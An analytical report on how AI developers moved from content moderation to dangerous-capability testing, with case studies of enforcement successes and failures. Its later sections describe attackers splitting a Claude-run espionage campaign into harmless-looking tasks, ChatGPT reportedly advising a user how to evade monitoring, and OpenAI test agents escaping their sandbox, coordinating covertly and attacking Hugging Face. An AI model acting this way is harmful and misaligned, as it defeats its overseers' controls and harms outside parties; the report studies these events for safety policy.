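It is hard to isolate the effect of enforcement habits at OpenAI and Anthropic, because some of their senior staff had worried about catastrophic AI risks from the start. Meta, by contrast, had moderated Facebook for more than a decade before it released its Llama 2 model, and the Chinese government regulated chatbots first as sources of forbidden content. Google is an intermediate case because it moderates YouTube but also owns DeepMind, which had long employed alignment researchers. If enforcement work naturally leads to testing models for weapons, hacking and autonomy capabilities, it should have done so in these three cases without outside pressure.

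### Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 as an open-weight model, so anyone could download its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and run it on their own computers. The accompanying paper, *Llama 2* (2023), sorted unsafe output into three groups: illicit and criminal activities, such as terrorism and theft; hateful and harmful activities, such as defamation and self-harm; and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine and money. Annotators wrote prompts to elicit each kind, using tricks such as role play, misspelling and false premises, and then wrote the answers the model should have given. Most of the list would have been familiar to Facebook's rule writers, except for unqualified advice, because bad advice on a social network comes from other users rather than the platform.

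More than 350 people then took part in red teaming, including employees, contract workers and staff of outside vendors. Meta measured progress by the number of prompts per tester per hour that drew a forbidden answer. For the smallest model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. Like OpenAI's policy tests of GPT-4, this measured how readily the model gave forbidden answers rather than what it was capable of.

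Meta's researchers described their weapons testing in one sentence and said they would continue it. They had tested whether the models could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, found little and mitigated what they found. This is the earliest such test that Meta is known to have published. The researchers did not include a threat model, a comparison with other tools or a count of attempts, and they did not say who ran the test. Their list of the red team's fields of expertise includes cybersecurity, election fraud, misinformation and creative writing, but not biology, chemistry or nuclear physics, though the list may be incomplete.

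Meta's researchers did a great deal of work before release, and wrote that studying how people use a model after release is not enough to identify its risks. But they mostly looked for text that a moderator would remove, and the habit of waiting for abuse doesn't explain this focus. Four months earlier, OpenAI had published the GPT-4 system card with its weapons tests, and Meta's researchers described red teaming as something developers of other models had already done.

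Meta's claim to have mitigated the weapons findings is also weaker than the same claim would be from a company that sells access to its models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards by training it further, then pass the altered copy to others. An open-weight developer cannot monitor traffic or ban accounts, so it has more reason than OpenAI had to find out in advance what its model can do.

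### Llama 3 and Meta's safety framework

A year later, Meta devoted a section of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological weapons. Several of the cyber tests still measured whether a model would comply with harmful requests or could be misled. The largest model complied with 10.4% of requests to run malicious code, compared with 3.8% for the next largest. Llama 3 was also more easily misled by instructions hidden in its input than GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro were. In a test of persuasion, one Llama 3 model both played the victim and judged how well the attacker had done, which made the test fairly weak.

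In another test, Meta measured ability directly by having two Llama 3 models attack a vulnerable computer over a network. The models found the services running on it but never got in, in 20 attempts by one and 23 by the other. By the same calculation that applies to a clean sample of posts, 23 failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 12%. An attacker with a 12% chance per attempt would need only a few dozen attempts to be almost sure of success. Meta also ran an uplift test to find out whether Llama 3 could meaningfully improve people's ability to plan chemical or biological attacks, which is a much better question than the one behind the Llama 2 red teaming.

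In February 2025 Meta published a safety framework that covers severe risks. METR included it and Google DeepMind's in a comparison of twelve policies, and both companies commit to a schedule of evaluations in theirs. Meta had gone from one sentence on weapons to a standing policy in about nineteen months. It ran one of the largest content moderation operations in the world throughout, so it did not have to abandon the old method to adopt the new one.

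### Google

Google published its report on PaLM 2, the model behind its Bard chatbot, in May 2023, two months after the GPT-4 system card. It then joined the other large American developers in making safety commitments at the White House, and Google DeepMind published its dangerous capability evaluations in March 2024.

The order of events is consistent with Google following OpenAI, but DeepMind had its own route to the same tests. Beth Barnes, whose team tested whether GPT-4 could replicate itself, had worked on alignment at DeepMind. Researchers moved between these labs and read each other's work, so it makes little sense to ask which company invented the idea. It is more useful to ask whether anyone on the content side of Google requested the tests, but the dates don't show this.

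By late 2025 Google DeepMind had a more developed system. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that the company tested biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological capabilities against a first "uplift" level, with a lower alert threshold for early warning. The model under review had not reached that threshold.

### China's question banks

In February 2024 TC260, a Chinese cybersecurity standards committee, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which sets technical requirements for companies that offer generative AI to the public. The document supports a regulation under which companies file their services with the authorities and submit a safety assessment. Its drafters came from government bodies, universities and companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

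The document lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, promoting terrorism and spreading false information
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as copyright infringement
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation
- two kinds of inaccuracy or unreliability in sensitive services such as medicine

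A company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. It samples at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of every listed risk. People, keyword lists and classifiers each check a sample. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer and at most 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by having its model refuse everything sensitive.

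The rest closely resembles the enforcement loop. Companies must take complaints, employ monitoring staff, and suspend service to users who enter illegal content three times in a row or five times in a day. They should update the keywords weekly and the questions monthly.

Pass rates of this kind suit harms for which the average result matters more than any single failure. Suppose a company includes the minimum 50 questions on promoting terrorism in a bank of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 and passed everything else would score 97.5% and pass the test. In the refusal test, the minimum is 20 such questions in a bank of 500, or about 12 in a sample of 300. A model that answered all 12 and refused the rest would have a refusal rate of 96% and also pass. A regulator might reasonably accept such failures for minor insults, but not for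 weapons instructions.

The drafters included a clause telling companies to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons, but they set no test for any of these risks. A weapons recipe might count as "other content" that the law prohibits, but it would be treated only as forbidden text, not as evidence of a dangerous capability.

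In November 2025, a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), replaced the technical document. It keeps the 31 risks and the 90% pass rate but drops the clause on weapons and self-replication from the main requirements, probably because it is meant mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The companies tested speech, in line with the mandate's focus on public speech.

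### China's frontier-risk tests

Research institutes ran the tests for capabilities that had not yet caused harm. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Its researchers assessed recent models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. They used red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for early warning. No model crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or autonomous AI research, but some reasoning models crossed it for self-replication or deception.

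This may not have been China's first such test, but it is the earliest broad set of tests in this report's record. The laboratory had also helped draft the 2024 content standard, which set rules about forbidden text, and seventeen months later it tested for self-replication. It is unclear whether the same people did both. The February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), used harder cyber scenarios and covered five areas, which did not include biological or chemical risks.

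Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, launched a platform that tracks models from 15 developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes it as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The China Academy of Information Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks in February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The academy had tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that it anonymised most of the results, so readers could learn that some Chinese models were risky but not which ones. The older concerns remain, and in July 2026 Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model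 risks*, reported on a state-led benchmark that deals with data leaks and false answers.

China's AI safety framework also recognises that advanced AI might gain resources, replicate itself and seek power, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. In May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three government bodies better known for controlling content named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. They told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that Beijing released an updated risk framework in September while rejecting an American plan to slow frontier development.

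Few of these efforts have led companies to publish results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the firm found published safety results for only 31 of the models, even counting tests for toxic language. Nine of the 31 had results by launch. None of the major developers had released a frontier text model with published tests across cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. SemiAnalysis also found that the national framework sets no binding duties linked to what a model can do.

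The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look worse than they are. It covers releases back to 2021, when hardly anyone published weapons tests, and the 857 releases must include many minor versions. Companies may also have tested in private, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. The finding that no model had tests in all three areas is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on how one counts releases.

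### The dates compared

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, among them Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised at the White House to test their models before release, including for biological and cyber risks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group that included Zhipu AI pledged to publish, by the next summit in Paris in February 2025, frameworks for evaluating and managing severe risks.

| Date | Shared events | Meta | Google | China |
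|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 system card | | | |
| May 2023 | | | PaLM 2 report | |
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Llama 2, with one sentence on weapons tests | | |
| February 2024 | | | | TC260 document with 31 content risks |
| March 2024 | | | Dangerous capability evaluations | |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | | | |
| July 2024 | | Llama 3, with cyber and uplift tests | | |
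| February 2025 | Paris summit | Safety framework | | |
| July 2025 | | | | Shanghai laboratory's tests in seven areas |
| November 2025 | | | | National content standard takes effect |
| February 2026 | | | | State-backed benchmark adds frontier risks |
| November 2026 | | | | Z.ai and Concordia AI's open-weight framework |

Every capability test in the three right-hand columns came after the GPT-4 system card, which suggests that the practice spread from a few labs to the others through imitation, staff moves or political pressure. The form of the tests also suggests this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers' safety frameworks have much in common, and most focus on CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the Shanghai laboratory's evaluations as building on global best practices. Companies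 that had developed the idea independently from their own moderation records would probably have produced more varied lists. A minority of frameworks do include child sexual exploitation or large-scale discrimination, which are closer to a platform's usual concerns.

The dates don't rule out that these companies would have tested for such dangers on their own. Nobody can observe what Meta would have done if it had never seen the GPT-4 system card, and the table records when companies published, not when they began testing. Models everywhere were also improving, which could have led several labs to the same tests at about the same time without copying one another.

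The commitments explain less than their place in the table suggests. Meta published its sentence on weapons three days before the White House announcement, so the companies may have been promising what they already did, although they had presumably negotiated the text for some time. The Seoul commitments more plausibly explain Meta's framework, which appeared days before the deadline. But they had little visible effect on the Chinese companies that signed. None had fulfilled the pledge when AI Frontiers assessed them in 2025, and none appears in METR's comparison. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that 17 Chinese companies endorsed a separate set of domestic commitments, but DeepSeek did not take part when the industry renewed them.

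### Did weaker models need fewer tests?

A less critical explanation for the delay is that Meta, Google and the Chinese developers may have had weaker models than OpenAI, and so less reason to look for dangerous abilities. For example, a developer does not need a virologist to test a model that struggles with school chemistry.

The Llama 2 paper offers some support. In Meta's own comparison, human raters preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model on 36% of prompts, preferred ChatGPT on 32.5%, and called 31.5% ties. The Llama model also clearly beat a version of Google's PaLM. The prompts included no coding or reasoning, the skills that matter most for hacking, so the model may have been weaker relative to ChatGPT than these figures suggest. Since GPT-4 had proved poor at exploiting software flaws and unable to replicate itself, a short passage on weapons may have fairly reflected the danger.

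But this explanation doesn't account for why Meta tested Llama 2 for weapons capabilities at all. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which was roughly as capable, without publishing anything similar. The spread of the practice between labs explains Meta's testing better than Llama 2's capabilities do, because the GPT-4 system card had set an example between the two releases.

The explanation that models were too weak to be worth testing has also become much less convincing for China. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that the cyber abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026. Z.ai had reported no results on cyber benchmarks. A missing mandate, a lack of specialists or commercial haste are all better explanations than weakness. CAISI's judgements deserve some caution because it works for a government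 that competes with China over AI, but here it rated the Chinese model's abilities highly.

### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

The most systematic independent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the index, published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The grades below cover the areas most relevant to this comparison. "Risk Assessment" includes dangerous capability evaluations, uplift trials and outside testing, while "Current Harms" includes safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.

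| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did moderately well on current harms and failed on risk assessment, as one would expect of companies whose regulator tests content. In the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers praised Chinese practices that domestic rules require, such as content labelling and incident reporting. Meta has the longest history of content moderation in the table, yet its grade for current harms is lower than its grade for risk assessment. The current harms category is broad, so the grade doesn't measure Meta's moderation alone,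 but long experience of enforcement evidently didn't guarantee a good grade. Google DeepMind has caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic on risk assessment, though none of the three got better than a C+.

FLI's views affect what the index measures. Existential safety, on which no company got better than a D+, is one of the six areas and counts for a sixth of the overall grade. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. FLI chose the reviewers, who include the leader of a group that campaigns for AI regulation and the initiator of a well-known statement on AI risk. Reviewers who see AI as a normal technology would probably have graded differently.

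FLI also acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, so it can't easily tell whether a company does little safety work or just publishes little about it. This matters most for the Chinese companies, of which only Z.ai answered FLI's survey. To reduce the problem, FLI gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, but that wouldn't show whether a company had run tests it didn't publish.

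FLI recommended that Z.ai publish a full safety framework and stop simply deferring to government guidance. Four months later, Z.ai and Concordia AI published the open-weight framework by Tse and colleagues. It is guidance for developers in general and does not commit Z.ai to testing its next model and publishing the results. The framework covers misuse and accidents but leaves out loss of control, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes that danger worse. For misuse, they argue that developers who cannot monitor or withdraw a model should set lower triggers for concern than companies that sell access do, and apply them before release.

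## ChatGPT and Claude, 2025–2026: what enforcement catches and misses

OpenAI and Anthropic can search users' conversations for misuse and close the accounts responsible, which developers of open-weight models cannot do. In 2025 Anthropic's investigators broke up a spying operation, while OpenAI failed to notice ordinary spam for four months.

### A spying operation run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its tool for programmers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002, broke into a handful of them.

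The operators had built software that split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and handed them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defences. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, and Claude did most of the rest. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing an attack on it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work.

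Claude's training to refuse harmful requests did not stop the attack, and the stronger classifiers Anthropic had introduced under ASL-3 in May at first covered only biological weapons. The attack was eventually detected because it was so persistent. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, faster than any person could type. Over the next ten days investigators traced and banned the accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

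The enforcement loop worked quickly on this difficult case, although some of the intrusions had already succeeded. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long it went unnoticed.

Other parts of the account are also hard to check. Anthropic names no victims, doesn't set out its evidence that the group worked for China, and gives none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own records. It based its best-known claim, that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but gave no formula. In its two worked examples, human work took up only about 3–5% of the time, so the 10–20% estimate for human effort must include other work, such as choosing targets. The estimate probably leaves out the labour of building the attack software. Claude also reported passwords that didn't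 work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic had already learned from capability tests that its models could help hackers. It had recently argued that AI had become useful for real cyberattacks, citing a doubling of the models' abilities in six months. When it investigated this campaign, the company found that someone was already using those abilities, sooner and on a larger scale than it had expected.

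### Questions about poisons and biological weapons

On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into people who had asked chatbots about weapons. Its sources included current and former employees of the major AI labs. According to Pearl's summary, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026), OpenAI had found hundreds of users around the world asking ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. Biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons.

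Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's safety measures had become "significantly stronger" and that it trains its models to refuse such requests and tests them before release. OpenAI also said that it informs the police when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. Users put similar questions to Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

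Finding a few hundred such people among hundreds of millions of users is a considerable achievement for an enforcement team. It was possible because someone had already decided that the subject was dangerous. OpenAI's 2022 classifier would not have screened for these conversations. But ChatGPT had already answered some of these users' questions, and they still have that information after their accounts are closed.

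OpenAI's expectation that its models would become dangerous in this way did not come from these users. In June 2025 the company said it was increasing its tests because models might soon be capable of "novice uplift", meaning they could help people with little scientific knowledge make dangerous weapons, according to Fortune (2025). The Preparedness Framework had described that level of ability before the users asked their questions. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the main worry was copying threats that experts already knew well, not inventing new ones.

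OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk for biology in the summer of 2025 but lowered the rating that autumn, although its staff had kept finding worrying answers after the release, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which cites the Journal. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals could hinder health researchers. This seems to support the business strategy explanation, since the enforcement staff had found the problem and others decided how much it mattered. The evidence is not conclusive, because the sources are mostly anonymous and OpenAI may have had test results that justified a lower rating.

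The experts who read the conversations could tell whether an answer was correct, but not whether the user could have acted on it. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably more dangerous than AI models for now. In that summer's laboratory trial, AI gave novices no clear advantage on the central tasks. This also suggests that a correct answer is weak evidence of uplift, although it doesn't show that the ChatGPT users were harmless.

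The rule for telling the police also suits this danger badly. Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon might need months or years, and for most of that time the threat would not look imminent, as a threat to attack a school tomorrow would. The person asking might also be a novelist, a student or someone testing the chatbot. US law lets the companies decide whether to tell the police. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the authorities within seven days, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). The most serious cases would go to congressional leaders within 48 hours.

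### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI applied the same standard of imminent and credible risk to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a young woman in Canada who wrote to ChatGPT about gun violence. On 10 February 2026, at age 18, she killed her mother and stepbrother, then five students and an educational assistant at a school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports these facts.

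OpenAI had closed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to the Canadian government. An automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and reviewers considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They banned her but saw no "credible and imminent planning". About a dozen employees took part in the debate, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing the Wall Street Journal. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

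Detection therefore worked. The weak point was the decision about whether to contact the police, and O'Leary's description of what has changed suggests why. OpenAI made its criteria for contacting them more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the "target, means, and timing" of an attack. Facebook's moderators had looked for nearly the same details in violent threats. Those details are a sensible test of a public threat, which is meant to frighten a particular person, but a user who talks privately to a chatbot is not threatening anyone by doing so and has less reason to mention a date or a place.

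OpenAI now has mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian law enforcement, local sources of help for users in distress, and regular checks on how sensitive the automated detection is.

She wrote that OpenAI had begun working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", so some of the changes may have come before the shooting, although the letter does not give exact dates. Enforcement teams usually apply a revised rule to new cases. If OpenAI had also applied this one to the accounts it had already banned for violence, it might have found the shooter's in time. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked for such a review in March, when he told OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman,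 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). By September the company had undertaken a review of past cases, according to his office (Narcity, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*).

The ban achieved little because Van Rootselaar had another account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it did not detect her, and the company found the account only after her name became public.

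In September 2026 the American magazine Mother Jones published what it described as the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. CityNews' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) reports the magazine's claims that OpenAI had closed her original account over talk of an attack on a well-known shopping mall, and that on her other account ChatGPT gave her tactical advice and told her how to avoid attracting attention again. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) says a second article, in November, described conversations about a gun-related device she had made. These details remain unconfirmed, because Mother Jones had not disclosed its sources for the September article and OpenAI has not answered requests for comment. If they are right, her messages in June 2025 named a target, though not the one she attacked,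 and ChatGPT also helped her get around OpenAI's own monitoring, a problem that reviewing one user's messages would not have prevented.

Judging what OpenAI should have done in this case is easier than writing a rule for every case. Suppose reviewers look at 10,000 accounts a year that discuss violence, and ten of the users are planning an attack. If the reviewers refer nine of those ten to the police, and mistakenly refer 5% of everyone else, the police will receive about 510 names, only nine of which belong to people planning an attack. Officers may visit the other 500 over something they wrote as fiction or on a bad day. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues that companies should be more open about what they do with flagged conversations, instead of reporting more of them to the police.

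Canadian politicians have mostly wanted firmer duties. David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, asked for a single national threshold for reporting users. CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) reports that a federal bill, C-34, would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and to have procedures for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence, but that it was still before Parliament in September. The government of British Columbia, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI. Canada's AI Safety Institute gained access to the company's protocols in April, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). Its review was still under way in September.

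A dangerous capability evaluation would not have helped the people of Tumbler Ridge. Mass shootings happened long before chatbots. This one killed eight people, and OpenAI's framework covers only risks that could kill thousands. An employee reading the messages was more likely to notice the danger than someone testing the model's abilities.

### AkiraBot

In April 2025 the security company SentinelOne revealed that a program called AkiraBot had used an OpenAI model to send messages advertising dubious search-optimization services to more than 80,000 websites in four months. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* reports that OpenAI closed the account after SentinelOne's researchers told it about the campaign. Spam is the oldest kind of online abuse, and OpenAI had dealt with it since GPT-3, so its enforcement team should have been good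 at catching it.

AkiraBot used the model to write a different message for each website, which got past filters that look for identical text. Goldstein and colleagues had predicted that propagandists would use the same method, so neither the harm nor the method was new.

OpenAI hasn't publicly explained the delay, as far as is known, but the campaign's size suggests a reason. It reached about 650 websites a day, which is hardly noticeable for a service with OpenAI's traffic. A request to write a friendly message to a small business about its website is also what an honest marketing agency would send. The messages became spam when the program posted them on thousands of sites whose owners had not asked for them, which OpenAI could not see. The website owners could see the spam but had no obvious way of knowing which company's model had written it.

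The operators of GTG-1002 benefited from the same difficulty when they divided their attacks into harmless-looking jobs, but they stood out because they sent several requests a second. A spammer who stays within a normal customer's limits gives investigators much less to notice, even if the abuse is of a familiar kind.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, with no customer involved. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet, but they escaped. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its technical report. The Decoder describes the escape and the attack as undetected.

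After a short independent investigation, METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

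The danger came from use inside the company, as Beth Barnes had warned in 2023 that it might. No user had broken a rule, so the enforcement process had no account to suspend and no customer to report to the police.

Some enforcement methods could still have been useful. Anthropic found GTG-1002 because of unusually sustained activity, and 70,000 messages between agents that should not have been able to communicate are at least as unusual. Enforcement staff also know how to search logs for accounts that are secretly cooperating. But someone would have had to ask them to watch the company's own tests and give them the authority to stop one, which is the equivalent of banning an account.

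The incident also weakens the idea that capability tests are a safe alternative to learning from release. OpenAI was measuring a dangerous ability in advance, and the test harmed another company. An evaluation of hacking skills needs an environment the model cannot escape, which is harder to build for more capable models.

### What the records add to a threat model

Enforcement records can replace some of the guesswork in a threat model with observation. OpenAI has caught so many scams that its investigators describe a common three-step pattern: the scammer approaches the victim, tries to stir up strong feelings such as love or fear, and demands money. A tester could use this pattern to decide which parts of a fraud to measure.

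Scammers often use ChatGPT for ordinary tasks. Some workers at a romance scam in Cambodia asked it for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". The operation had separate departments for finding victims and receiving them, and used the model to write daily reports on how much money each victim might still have. Another group ran fake law firms that promised to recover the losses of people who had already been cheated, and used ChatGPT most often for translation. Someone designing a fraud test without seeing such cases would probably concentrate on persuasive writing and might not think to include translation or office work.

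The GTG-1002 attackers relied mostly on freely available security tools, so tests of a model's hacking skills should give it those tools. They hid their purpose by splitting the attack into smaller tasks, so testers should check whether a model that refuses a whole attack will carry it out in pieces. They were also professionals who wanted to save labour, whereas many threat models concern a novice who needs help with one difficult step. A model might help professionals a great deal and novices very little, or the reverse, and a test of only one group would miss the difference.

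Investigators now have much more material than they did in 2025. Anthropic published another misuse report in September 2026, and a public catalogue of malware research links that report to 37 numbered groups.

Like the propaganda reports, these records cover only people a company caught on its own service, and the evidence about even those people can be weak. OpenAI based its estimates of how much money the scammers made mostly on what the scammers had typed, which it couldn't verify.

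### The level of ability at which to act

Enforcement records are a poor guide to how capable a model is, because the number of successful misuses that a company sees depends on three things at once:

successes seen = attempts × share that succeed × share that the company notices

Suppose a company finds four successful attacks in a year. There may have been 400 attempts, of which 10% succeeded, and the company noticed 10% of the successes. Or there may have been eight attempts, of which half succeeded, and the company noticed every success. The company's records would show four attacks in both cases, even though the model was five times as effective in the second.

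A capability threshold concerns only the share of attempts that succeed. Laboratory testers can measure that share because they decide how many attempts to make and observe every result. GTG-1002's success against a handful of its roughly 30 targets does not measure Claude's ability, because the group chose the targets, people approved each important step, and Anthropic cut the campaign short.

Enforcement records and capability evaluations are more useful together. Suppose that 300 people a year ask a model how to make a weapon, and a careful evaluation finds that each has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding with its help. The expected number of successes is 0.03 a year, or one in about 33 years. A year later the company releases a better model, and the evaluation finds that the chance has risen to one in 100, which raises the expected number to three a year. The enforcement team would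 report 300 questions and close 300 accounts in both years.
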